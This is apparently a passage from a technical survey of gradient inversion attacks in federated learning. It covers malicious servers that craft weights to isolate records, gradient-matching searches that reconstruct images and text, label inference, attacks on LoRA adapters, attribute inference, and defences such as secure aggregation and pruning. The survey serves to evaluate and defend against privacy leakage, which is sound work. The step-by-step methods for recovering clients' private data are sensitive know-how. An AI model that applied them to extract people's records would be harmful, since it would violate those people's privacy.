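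With batches of 100 images and a layer of 1,000 neurons, Boenisch and colleagues raised the share of active neurons that isolate an ImageNet image from 4.4% to 51.4%. The share of images recovered by division rose less, from 22% to 46%, because many of those neurons isolated the same images. With 3,000 neurons, it reached 58%. On other datasets, with 1,000 neurons, the recovered share rose from 5% to 54% for MNIST, from 26% to 54% for CIFAR-10 and from 25% to 65% for film reviews.

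Peeling gains even more from chosen weights, because the server can keep the process from stalling by controlling how many examples activate each neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300 without any outside data. When they used one batch of similar data to help choose the weights, they recovered every record in batches of 512 from the phone sensor table. A server that only observes recovers just 48% of a batch of 128 from the same table.

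Many earlier attacks of this kind added a fully connected layer at the front of the network, which a client could notice. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the architecture unchanged. Its attack uses a fully connected layer that the network already has, recovers the activations that enter it for each example, and then works out which input caused them. There are often fewer usable activations than input values, so many inputs would fit. The attack chooses between them using the prior that natural images, like many sounds and text representations, are compressible, which means that a suitable mathematical description of them consists mostly of zeros. Among the inputs consistent with the activations, the attacker looks for the one whose description has the fewest nonzero terms.

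On ImageNet, with a four-layer convolutional network, the reconstructions had an average PSNR of 105 decibels for batches of 32, 91 for batches of 64 and 42 for batches of 256. At 105 and 91 decibels, the images are practically exact. Even at 42 decibels, the typical pixel error is less than 1% of the full range. The best competing attack reached 19 decibels for batches of 32 and 15 for batches of 256.

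A client that inspects the model may notice altered weights, but they are harder to spot than an added layer. In Boenisch and colleagues' attack on photographs, the altered weights had almost the same distribution as ordinary random weights. The server can also send the altered weights to a few chosen clients in a few rounds and train normally with everyone else. A dishonest server could therefore recover more from the same clients than a server that only observes recovers in a test.

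## Searching for inputs that reproduce an observed gradient

An attacker who cannot recover an input from the gradient by division can still search for it using gradient matching. The attacker guesses a batch, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the observed one. This requires only the model's architecture, its current parameters and the client's gradient, all of which a federated-learning server has. Gradient matching also works on convolutional networks and transformers, where division often fails, but the result is not guaranteed to be the client's data.

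### The basic search

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, gave the search its standard form:

1. The attacker fills a candidate batch with random inputs and random labels.
2. The attacker runs the candidate through the model and computes its gradient.
3. The attacker measures the distance between this gradient and the observed one.
4. The attacker differentiates the distance with respect to the candidate's values and moves them a short way in the direction that reduces it. The model's parameters stay fixed.
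5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the distance stops falling.

Most later attacks add a penalty for implausible data, so the attacker looks for the x and y that minimise

D(∇L(x, y), g) + β R(x)

Here g is the observed gradient and D is the distance. R is the prior term, which is small for plausible inputs, and β is its weight. Zhu and colleagues used the squared distance for D and no prior term.

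A model with one weight and one bias can illustrate the search. It predicts wx + b, and its loss is ½(wx + b − y)². At w = 1 and b = 0, the private record x = 2, y = 7 has the error signal 2 − 7 = −5, so the client sends a weight gradient of −10 and a bias gradient of −5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x = 2, so the search result is easy to check. If the attacker knows the label and starts at x = 1, both gradients of this candidate are −6, and their squared distance from the observed gradients is 4² + 1² = 17. With a learning rate of 0.01, the next two candidates are 1.42 and 1.60, at squared distances of 4.6 and 2.0, and further steps approach 2.

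A search that starts at x = 6 ends instead at x = 4.5, a local minimum of the distance. The gradients there are −11.25 and −2.5, and the distance is 7.8. The attacker would have a worse problem if the model had no bias, because they could not tell x = 5 from x = 2. At x = 5 the error signal is −2 and the weight gradient is −10, exactly the observed value.

Zhu and colleagues tested the search on small images, using networks with random weights. Step 4 differentiates a gradient, so it needs second derivatives, which ReLU does not usefully provide. They therefore replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function and removed strides, which make a convolutional layer skip positions. With these changes, the reconstructions were almost identical to the originals. The search converged slowly on batches at first, probably because the same images in any order give the same gradient. Updating one image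 at a time solved this.

### Reading the labels first

Searching for inputs and labels together often produces wrong labels. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient of a single example when the model trains with cross-entropy loss.

Let s₁, s₂, … be the model's class scores, pᵢ the probability it assigns to class i, and c the true class. The loss is

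L = −log p_c = −s_c + log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

As in the peeling example, the derivative of the loss with respect to sᵢ is pᵢ − 1 for the true class and pᵢ for every other class. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class has a negative derivative. The client doesn't send these derivatives, but it sends the gradient of the last layer's weights. As in any fully connected layer, the gradient for class i is this derivative times the layer's input, h. After ReLU or sigmoid, h contains no negative values, so only the true class's gradient has negative entries.

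For example, suppose three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second is correct, and h = (2, 1). The three weight gradients are (1, 0.5), (−1.4, −0.7) and (0.4, 0.2). Only the second has negative entries, which identifies the second class as the correct one.

In 1,000 trials per dataset, the joint search got the label wrong about 10% of the time for handwritten digits, 17% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for faces. The sign rule made no errors, and it holds at any stage of training.

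In a batch, positive contributions from other examples can hide a negative one. *See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) therefore takes the most negative entry for each class and, for a batch of K images, picks the K classes with the lowest values. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this identified 98% of the labels in batches of 96, compared with 82% for adding up each class's entries, the natural extension of the single-image rule. The method assumes that no label occurs twice, which is reasonable for a small random batch from 1,000 classes but not for a hospital's batch with two possible diagnoses.

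### Squared or cosine distance

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) replaced the squared distance with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The paper argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries information about the example's content. Gradients shrink as training continues, but their direction can still be informative.

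In the one-weight example, both gradients contain the error signal as a factor, so their direction depends only on x for any candidate below 7. The cosine distance therefore falls steadily from x = 6 to x = 2, and the false minimum at 4.5 disappears.

Geiping and colleagues also changed the optimiser. Earlier attacks used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective, and ReLU makes that curvature discontinuous. Their attack uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and passes it only the sign of each derivative. On a trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, the full attack's reconstructions of ten CIFAR-10 images had an average PSNR of 20.1 decibels. The average fell to 15.1 with the squared distance and to 5.1 with L-BFGS, so changing the optimiser mattered more than changing the distance.

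The cosine distance is not always better than the squared distance. On the small, smooth, untrained network from the 2019 work, the original combination of squared distance and L-BFGS reached 46 decibels, while the new attack reached only 18. Yin and colleagues preferred the squared distance for their own attack, and *GI-SMN* (2024) found that the two performed similarly but that squared error was more stable. Someone testing a pipeline should try both. Geiping and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the scenario, so if an attack fails with its default settings, that does not prove the data are safe.

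### Priors for natural images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbours, often after squaring them. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 has a squared penalty of 0.01, while 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 1.13. In the ResNet-18 test by Geiping and colleagues, removing this term lowered reconstruction quality by only 0.2 decibels.

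Yin and colleagues' attack, GradInversion, added much more specific information to the search by using batch-normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its mean and variance over the batch. Some distributed systems send these statistics to the server with the gradient. The attacker can then penalise candidates whose statistics differ from the reported ones at each of these layers.

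GradInversion also runs several searches from different random starts. Convolutional networks respond similarly to an object wherever it appears in an image, so separate searches tend to reconstruct the right object in slightly different positions. The attack aligns the candidates, averages them and penalises each one for differing from the average.

For batches of eight ImageNet photographs, random noise scored 10.0 decibels and gradient matching alone scored 10.8. Adding the image penalties raised this to 12.1, and adding the aligned group of searches raised it to 12.9. When the attacker had only the long-run averages stored in the model, and not the batch's own statistics, the full GradInversion attack scored 11.2. Geiping and colleagues' attack scored 11.7 on the same task, although GradInversion still did better on a perceptual measure. Much of the improvement therefore depends on whether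 clients report batch statistics, which a tester can easily check.

### Searching inside a generative model

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into a realistic image. An attacker with a generator trained on similar data can search for the code instead of the pixels. One common generator uses a code of 100 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The smaller search space contains fewer wrong answers, but the generator may be unable to produce the private image.

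*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs images in two stages. The attacker first searches for the best latent code, then fixes that code and adjusts a separate copy of the generator's weights for each image. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, in batches of four, searching over pixels gave 13.8 decibels, searching over codes gave 14.3, and the two stages together gave 15.6. Adjusting the weights of an untrained generator gave 14.7. Part of the gain therefore comes from the generator's architecture, which favours natural-looking images even before training.

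The attacker may not need to start with a generator. In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues trained one from the gradients that 200 clients sent over four rounds, and it gave better reconstructions of faces than a generator trained on unrelated images.

The attack in *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the code and then adjusts the values inside successive layers of the generator, keeping them close to those from the previous stage. This gives the search more freedom than adjusting the code alone, and it doesn't require fitting a new generator to every image.

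In early work, the search moved quickly from small images to photographs, but the quality of the reconstructions still varied considerably.

| Attack | Model attacked | Images | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | Untrained, smoothed | CIFAR, 32 × 32 | Up to 8 | Close copies with some artefacts |
| Geiping and colleagues, 2020 | Trained ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 1 | Most recognisable, some almost blank |
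| Geiping and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100, 32 × 32 | 100 | Most unrecognisable, a few clear |
| Yin and colleagues, 2021 | Pretrained ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 48 | About 28% identifiable |
| Jeon and colleagues, 2021 | Untrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 4 | Average of 15.6 decibels |

Yin and colleagues counted an image as identifiable if no other image in the dataset was closer to its reconstruction. The identifiable share nearly doubled when they built batches from the images with the largest gradients in each class. As with peeling, an average therefore understates the risk to the most exposed people.

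No single method has replaced these attacks. For fully connected ReLU networks, algebraic methods that recover the input exactly are usually stronger. For images, recent work has moved from GANs to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. *GUIDE* (2025) uses one to clean up candidate images during a search. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) applies one to gradients with added noise. Searching over pixels works badly there because the image that best fits a noisy gradient is distorted. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) found that when clients take several training steps before sending an update, Geiping and colleagues' attack and two newer attacks with stronger priors performed far worse than methods designed for such updates.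 Bouros and Liavas still chose Geiping and colleagues' attack in November 2026 as one of their two main baselines for images, because it needs neither a generator nor batch statistics.

### Text

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount. Zhu and colleagues searched over the words' embeddings and replaced each result with the word whose embedding was closest. They tested the attack on BERT, an early language model, using three sentences from a conference website. The search began with meaningless strings, and after 30 iterations it had recovered nearly all of the text, with a few errors where the model could split a word in more than one way.

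Text also gives the attacker an advantage because the vocabulary is finite. The gradient of the embedding layer may be nonzero only for words in the batch, which reveals an unordered list of those words. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) describes three later attacks, LAMP, DAGER and GRAB, that use the vocabulary to narrow down the possible words. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposed defence for language models, assumes an attacker who recovers words from the algebraic structure of a transformer's gradients without iterative search. A tester who runs only a gradient-matching search on text may therefore miss the stronger attack.

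### Low-rank adapters

Organisations that adapt a large pretrained model often train only a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, and trains only B and A. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 16, the client sends 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The attacker therefore has fewer equations to satisfy, so more candidate inputs fit the observed gradient.

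Badiya and colleagues studied this in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and add a positional embedding to each patch that encodes its position. With LoRA, these embeddings are usually frozen, so the client sends no gradient for them. Reconstructions often contained the right patches in the wrong places, because the rearranged image produced nearly the same gradient as the original.

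In their attack, the server prescribes a model with an extra, trainable positional embedding in nearly every block, so the client also sends gradients that depend on position. The search uses Jeon and colleagues' two-stage attack with the cosine distance. The following scores are in decibels and are for one training step.

| Images | Batch size | Ordinary LoRA model | With added positional embeddings |
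|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1 | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 12.1 | 21.0 |
| Cars, 64 × 64 | 1 | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Faces, 128 × 128 | 1 | 11.7 | 19.5 |

A lower rank gave little protection against the modified model. At rank 16, the added embeddings still improved the CIFAR-10 score by 10.7 decibels. The gains were smaller for batches of 16 and 32 images. With 16 images and several local training steps, even the modified model scored only 13 to 14 decibels.

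Badiya and colleagues call their server honest but curious because it openly declares the architecture and sends no secretly altered weights. Ordinary vision transformers don't have these extra embeddings, so the lower scores are the relevant ones for them, and the higher scores apply only when the server can choose the design. The lower scores are consistent with the results in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used a generator to attack unmodified LoRA transformers and did fairly well on small images but poorly on ImageNet photographs.

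Other attacks on adapters alter the weights. Badiya and colleagues place *MineGrad* (2026), which targets LoRA, in this group. They also note that DAGER, the text attack, works with LoRA only if the number of tokens is no greater than the rank. DAGER therefore does not work against a client who trains on long documents with a small rank.

### Recognising a failed search

When a search is stuck in a local minimum, the attacker sees the distance between the gradients stop falling while it is still large. The attacker can then restart from other random inputs and keep the run with the smallest distance. Geiping and colleagues allowed the older attack 16 restarts per image for this reason. When the search uses a generator, the distance can also level off early because no latent code produces the private image. Jeon and colleagues saw this in the first stage of their attack, and the distance fell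 again once they adjusted the generator's weights.

When several inputs have nearly the same gradient, the distance to the observed gradient becomes small, but different restarts lead to different images. Jeon and colleagues point out that different inputs can share nearly the same gradient even when the gradient contains far more numbers than the input. Fang and colleagues use the distance to choose among the outputs of different generator layers, but acknowledge that a smaller distance does not always mean a better image.

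Repeated labels in a batch make reconstructions less accurate. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images and varied how many had the same label. The reconstructions reached 22.0 decibels with four different labels, but only 14.0 with four identical ones. The gradient of one image was almost unrelated to that of the batch when the labels differed (a cosine of −0.03), but nearly parallel to it when all four matched (0.95). Tests commonly use batches with no repeated labels, so they can overstate the risk for data with few classes.

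A strong prior can hide an attack's failure. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that searches only for the latent code of a generator trained on ImageNet. Its images were sharp and showed the right kind of object, whatever the batch size. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise but kept the correct labels, the attack still produced plausible images of the right classes, so nearly all the information in the images had come from the labels and the generator rather than the gradient. On CIFAR-100, which looks quite different from the generator's training data, the images did not show the right kind of object.

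A trained classifier can have a milder effect of the same kind. Geiping and colleagues noticed that reconstructions from trained networks drifted towards typical features of the class. For example, a reconstructed capercaillie (a large grouse) had bluer feathers than the one in the original photograph.

Sharpness is therefore poor evidence of a leak. A tester can repeat the attack with noise in place of the gradient, and again with the gradient of different images that have the same labels. If the real attack's reconstructions are no closer to the private images than the reconstructions from these two runs, the gradient has revealed at most the labels.

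## How much gradients reveal under realistic federated training

Most tests of gradient inversion give the attacker the exact gradient of one batch. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways of running federated learning, FedSGD and FedAvg. Only FedSGD produces such a gradient, because each client computes one gradient on one batch and sends it. In FedAvg, each client takes many training steps, often one or more full passes through its data, and the server has only the parameters from before and after those steps.

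Researchers disagree about whether data can be reconstructed from gradients under realistic federated training. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) concluded in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* that existing attacks mostly fail. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that those attacks used a poor search method and that reconstruction still works with a better one.

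### What batches and local steps hide

A batch gradient is an average over examples, so it doesn't show what each one contributed. But it contains one average for each network parameter, and each average gives an attacker an equation for recovering the pixels. Fan and colleagues calculate that ResNet10, a small convolutional network, has 4.9 million parameters, while a batch of 128 handwritten digits has about 100,000 pixel values. The number of equations therefore doesn't rule out reconstruction from a large batch, although every extra image makes the search harder.

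Local steps cause a different problem for the attacker, because the server sees only the total change in the parameters. In the earlier example, the model predicts θx and the single record is x = 2, y = 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves θ from 0 to 1.2 and the second moves it to 1.92. Dividing the total change by the learning rate and the number of steps, then reversing the sign, gives an apparent gradient of −9.6. This is the average of −12 (the gradient at θ = 0) and −7.2 (the gradient at θ = 1.2). An attacker who knows that y = 6 and treats −9.6 as the gradient at θ = 0 concludes that x = 1.6 instead of 2.

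The attacker can correct this error by simulating the client, running each candidate x through the same two steps and comparing the final θ with 1.92. The true value, x = 2, gives exactly 1.92, but so does x = 3.12. In a neural network, the attacker differentiates through the whole simulated training run and must also account for not knowing how the client shuffled its records into batches.

The size of the error depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0001, the first step hardly moves θ, so the two gradients are almost equal, and even the attacker who ignores the second step gets x = 1.9996. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the same approximation in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* to prove that taking two local steps does not change the error bound of one algebraic attack on a two-layer network.

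Labels are also harder to infer when clients train for several steps. For one batch, the attacker can count the examples in a class from the last layer's bias gradient. Each example contributes its predicted probability for the class, minus 1 if it belongs to the class. If ten images have an average predicted probability of 0.1 for "cat", their probabilities add up to 1. If their contributions add up to −2, then 1 − (−2) = 3 of them are cats. Over several steps the predictions change, so the attacker has to interpolate between the model's behaviour before and after local training.

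### Nine attacks on simulated clients

Zhu, Huang and Xie tested nine earlier attacks, eight by the server and one by a client. In the basic setting, 100 clients each held about 500 small photographs and trained on 80% of them. Each round, a client made one pass in batches of 10, or about 40 steps, usually with a learning rate of 0.1. The researchers judged the results by eye and gave no similarity scores.

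The original gradient-matching attack of 2019 produced disordered images. Geiping and colleagues' attack, run here with simulated local steps, produced some vaguely recognisable ones, but it failed when clients had ten times as much data, used batches of 50 or made five passes over their data. An attack that searches the outputs of a trained generator produced clearer images when clients held more data, although more data should have made reconstruction harder. The attack failed with an untrained generator, so the images had come from the generator rather than the clients' data.

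Two results don't fit the study's broad conclusion. DLF, an attack designed for clients that take several local steps, recovered clear images from a network with one hidden layer when each client held only about 50 images. It needed a learning rate of 0.004 because its label counting broke down at 0.1. Robbing the Fed adds layers at the front of the model that sort images by brightness, so that the gradients of neighbouring neurons often differ by a single image. It kept working with larger batches, more data and more passes over it. However, a ResNet-18 with these layers failed to learn the task, while the ordinary one reached 86% accuracy.

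### A better search

Fan and colleagues argue that the older attacks stalled before matching the observed gradient, rather than finding a different image with the same gradient. They argue that this happened because the step sizes that reliably bring a candidate closer to the true image were very small and kept changing. Restarting the searches or temporarily enlarging the steps barely helped. One attack ended at a distance of about 0.2 from the observed gradient, while adding noise of 16/255 to every pixel of the true image changed the gradient by less than 0.1. For a single image, Fan and colleagues also cite a theorem that different inputs to a fully connected network have different gradients. The theorem doesn't extend to batches, for which Pan and colleagues constructed unrecognisable images with practically the same gradient as the originals.

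If D is the distance between the gradients, a search step of size η changes the candidate's squared distance from the true input x as follows:

‖x_new − x‖² = ‖x_old − x‖² − 2η⟨x_old − x, ∇D⟩ + η²‖∇D‖²

The step helps only if the middle term outweighs the last one. FedLeak, an attack by Fan and colleagues, is designed to improve both terms. It compares only the half of the gradient entries that are largest for the current candidate, which should point the search more directly at x. It also blends the derivatives at the candidate and at a nearby point, which penalises steep regions with little computation. For CIFAR-10 batches of 32, matching half the entries gave 21.3 decibels, compared with 15.1 for matching all of them.

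Fan and colleagues surveyed medical applications and software libraries to choose realistic settings. They chose batches of 16 to 64, with either one local step or one pass through the data. In most tests, they attacked a ResNet10 pretrained on ImageNet at six points between the start of training and round 10,000. The scores below are in decibels and are for one local step.

| Images | FedLeak, batch of 16 | FedLeak, batch of 64 | Best competitor, batch of 16 |
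|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.1 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | 20.1 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| Skin lesions | 23.4 | 22.2 | 14.5 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 18.4 | 16.1 | 11.3 |

On the tissue images, the reconstruction score fell from 18.4 with one local step to 15.6 with four and 13.6 with twelve. With twelve steps, three volunteers found a strong overlap in content for 20% of the reconstructions, compared with 0.35% for the best competing attack. The stage of training mattered less. In the first round, reconstructions from batches of 32 scored 19.6 decibels with an untrained network and 17.7 with a pretrained one, and the attack's success hardly changed after the first several rounds. FedLeak also inferred 97% of the labels correctly on ImageNet in batches of 64.

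These scores probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. Fan and colleagues compare each private image with the closest reconstruction, so one reconstruction can count for several images. They also don't report how well an average tissue image would score, which matters when the images in a dataset look alike.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Zhu, Huang and Xie | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
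| Attacks | Nine earlier ones | FedLeak and five earlier ones |
| Local steps | About 40, and up to about 400 | 1 to 12 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, or 0.004 for DLF | 0.0001 |
| Starting weights | Mostly random | Mostly pretrained |
| Measure | Inspection by eye | Similarity scores and volunteers |

The learning rate may explain as much of the disagreement as the attack does. At a rate of 0.0001, twelve steps on batches of 16 produce almost the same update as one gradient over 192 images. Fan and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to this larger effective batch. Forty steps at 0.1 move the model much further, and the update resembles a single gradient much less. Neither study tested FedLeak under those conditions.

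The sceptical result therefore holds for older attacks on clients that do a lot of training between messages, but it does not show that such clients are safe. In the 2026 work on path integrals, attacks designed for several training steps did far better than Geiping and colleagues' method. Large batches alone are weak protection, as the 2026 peeling results show for networks with a fully connected first layer.

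### Inferring one column from a client's model

Local training that hides whole records can still expose a protected attribute. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows every other attribute of a client's records and the value the model learns to predict, such as income. Earlier attacks looked for the values of the protected attribute whose gradient best matched the client's updates. In one test on census data, this method reached 71% accuracy on a classification task. On a regression task, where the model predicts a number, accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, once the client held more than 256 records.

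The alternative is to use the model itself. For each person, the attacker tries both values of the attribute and keeps the one with the smaller prediction error. Suppose a linear model of medical charges, in thousands of dollars, adds 20 for smokers. If the other attributes predict 8 and the actual charge is 26, the remaining 18 is closer to 20 than to 0, so the attacker guesses that the person smokes. The guess can be wrong only if the model's error for that person is at least 10, half the effect of smoking. For a model with mean squared error E and a coefficient c on the attribute, it follows that

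accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E/c²

With c = 20 and E = 25, at least 75% of the guesses are right.

The bound rises as the model fits the client's records more closely, so the attacker wants the model that the client would reach by training alone. In linear regression with full-batch steps, an observer can calculate that model exactly from d + 1 exchanges, where d is the number of parameters. For example, a client training a one-parameter model returns 2 when the server sends 0, and 3.5 when the server sends 3, so training changes the parameter by 2 and 0.5. The change is a linear function of the value sent and reaches zero at 4, which is the client's own optimum.

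For neural networks, the observer uses the last model the client returned. A malicious server can do better by sending the client updated versions of the client's own model instead of the average, so that the client keeps fitting its own data.

| Data and hidden attribute | Gradient attack | Client's last model | Malicious server, 50 extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in Louisiana, gender | 60% | 75% | 94% |
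| Income across the US, gender | 55% | 56% | 78% |
| Medical charges, smoking | 87% | 96% | 97% |

The Louisiana result depends partly on the researchers' split of the data, which strengthened the link between gender and income within each client. With a random split, the observer did slightly worse than the gradient attack. The smoking figures are plain accuracy, so each may partly reflect how common non-smokers are. But local training had a clear effect. With five passes per round, an observer's gradient attack fell to chance, while the attack on the client's last model barely changed. In preliminary tests on classification, the gradient attack was stronger.

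### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random mask of 40. The first adds it to its value of 3 and sends 43, and the second subtracts it from its value of 5 and sends −35. The server adds the messages and gets 8, the same sum it would get without the mask, so the protocol doesn't have to reduce the model's accuracy.

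In Fan and colleagues' test on tissue images, FedLeak became much weaker with two clients per round and failed with three, whose updates together covered 576 images. Real rounds usually include more clients, typically 5 to 10 for organisations such as hospitals and hundreds to thousands for phones, according to Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues. The main drawback is the extra computation, which takes about 700 seconds per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for training.

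Fan and colleagues did not adapt their attack to secure aggregation. Liu and colleagues point out that a sum of gradients is equivalent to the gradient of one larger batch, so an attack that can handle that batch still recovers records, although it can't tell whose they are. A malicious server can also send crafted parameters that remove the other clients' gradients from the sum. Against attribute inference, secure aggregation hides the client's returned model, but the attacker still has the shared model.

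### Pruning and other compression

Pruning sets the entries of a gradient that are smallest in magnitude to zero. For example, pruning half of (−10, 0.3, 5, −0.1) leaves (−10, 0, 5, 0). It was first used to save computation and bandwidth, but it also removes information.

Liu and colleagues compared pruning with other defences on CIFAR-10, scoring each against the most successful of four attacks. They measured damage to training by the final training loss, not test accuracy. For batches of eight, pruning 90% of the gradient entries gave a reconstruction error of 0.29 and a training loss of 0.34. Strong random noise protected less, with an error of 0.24, and damaged training much more, with a loss of 1.54. Clipping, which shrinks a gradient that is too long, left the error at 0.16. This is unsurprising, because clipping multiplies every entry by the same number and so preserves the gradient's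 direction. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning was the best defence they tested.

Later results weaken that conclusion. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, also pruned 90% of gradient entries on CIFAR-10, which lowered test accuracy from 91.2% to 89.7%. The SSIM of Geiping and colleagues' attack fell from 0.47 to 0.04, but that of CI-Net, a newer generative attack, fell only from 0.99 to 0.85. Fan and colleagues found that FedLeak did about as well with only the largest 20% of entries as with the full gradient. Pruning keeps the largest entries, and an attacker who knows about it can ignore the entries set to zero. None of Liu and colleagues' four attacks was built specifically to exploit pruning.

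Quantisation, which stores each entry with fewer bits, did no better. In Fan and colleagues' tests with one local step, it lowered the quality of FedLeak's reconstructions below 10 decibels only at a setting where the model's accuracy was 10%.

### Altered inputs and features

A client can also alter its training data with MixUp, which replaces examples with weighted averages of pairs, such as 70% of one image and 30% of another, and mixes their labels in the same proportions. Even a perfect reconstruction then yields a blend that the attacker still has to separate. Liu, Fan, Ren and their colleagues did not test MixUp, so their experiments don't show how much it reduces accuracy or how well it resists an attacker who tries to unmix the images. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated MixUp's value for regression.

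Soteria works on features instead of inputs, masking part of the gradient of the last fully connected layer to hide the representation of the data. In Ren and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points and reduced the SSIM of the CI-Net attack's reconstructions from 0.99 to 0.41. It made no difference to that attack on chest X-rays. Ren and Zhang did not adapt any of the attacks to Soteria.

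### Defences as control functions

Ren and Zhang describe every defence as a function C that turns the true gradient g into the one the client sends. A good C must satisfy two conditions. Training must end at nearly the same loss as it would without the defence, and any input whose gradient equals C(g) must lie far from the private input. The second condition does not rule out defences that fail against an attacker who knows C. For example, doubling every gradient could satisfy it, but such an attacker could recover g by halving the result.

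Their own defence, NODE, adds noise perpendicular to the gradient and keeps the cosine between the true and protected gradients at a fixed value α. For g = (3, 4) and α = 0.2, the client could send (−16.6, 18.7), which is five times as long as g but has the same component along g. The noise shrinks with the gradients, so it interferes less with the end of training than constant-size noise.

The table gives results for chest X-rays. Lower SSIM means better protection.

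| Defence | Test accuracy | SSIM, Geiping and colleagues' attack | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Pruning | 86.1% | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Constant noise, scale 0.004 | 85.0% | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Soteria | 89.0% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Random dropout of gradient entries | 86.2% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 89.8% | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

NODE has the best balance in this table, but all five attacks in the study were standard attacks not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knows that α = 0.2 can calculate the length of the true gradient and search for inputs whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.2, rather than 1, with the observed one.

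NODE cannot give the same differential-privacy guarantee as ordinary noise, although Ren and Zhang state that it does. With α = 0.2, the protected gradient is always exactly five times as long as the true one, so two datasets whose gradients differ in length can never produce the same output, which no finite ε allows.

### What a leakage test must report

Fan and colleagues list eight factors that affect an attack's success: batch size, model, dataset, training stage, initial weights, auxiliary information, local steps and defences. Their list omits the learning rate, without which the number of local steps says little. A reader who wants to judge a test needs at least the following:

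- the batch size, local steps, learning rate and number of records per client, and how many clients' updates the server sees as one sum
- the architecture, including the activation function, since Ren and Zhang's sigmoid networks are easier to attack than most
- the initial weights and the rounds in which the attack took place
- whether the attacker knew the labels, inferred them or searched for them, and how often classes repeated within a batch
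- any batch statistics, similar data or trained generator available to the attacker, and whether the server changed the model
- how the test matched reconstructions to records, how the scores varied between records, and what the same attack produced without the real gradient
- the test accuracy with and without each defence, at the strength used against the attack
- whether the attacker knew the defence and changed the attack to suit it

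## Comparing a model before and after an update or a deletion

An attacker can sometimes infer an unpublished gradient by comparing two versions of a model. A federated-learning server can do this with the parameters from before and after a client's training step. Outside federated learning, the comparison is also possible when an operator updates a model with new data or removes someone's data on request. *TRACE* (2026) points out that the old version is often still available because companies keep it for rollback, auditing or debugging.

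### New records in an updated model

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, attacked online-learning models through their predictions alone. Their attacker can't see the parameters, but knows the architecture and has data similar to the training data. The attack learns from examples how a change in predictions relates to the records that caused it:

1. The attacker picks 100 probe inputs and collects the model's class probabilities for them before and after the update. With ten classes, subtracting one set from the other gives 1,000 numbers.
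2. The attacker trains a stand-in for the model on their own data and makes 10,000 updated versions of it, each with new records that the attacker knows.
3. The attacker probes every version in the same way, which gives 10,000 pairs of a prediction change and its cause.
4. The attacker trains a neural network on these pairs to turn a prediction change into records, and applies it to the change in the real model.

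When the update contained a single record, the attack inferred the record's class correctly 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, 68% on MNIST and 97% on check-in data for places in New York. It also reconstructed the record. Using a random record of the same class in place of the reconstruction gave about twice the mean squared error on CIFAR-10 and the check-in data, but an error only 22% higher on MNIST, where digits of the same class look alike.

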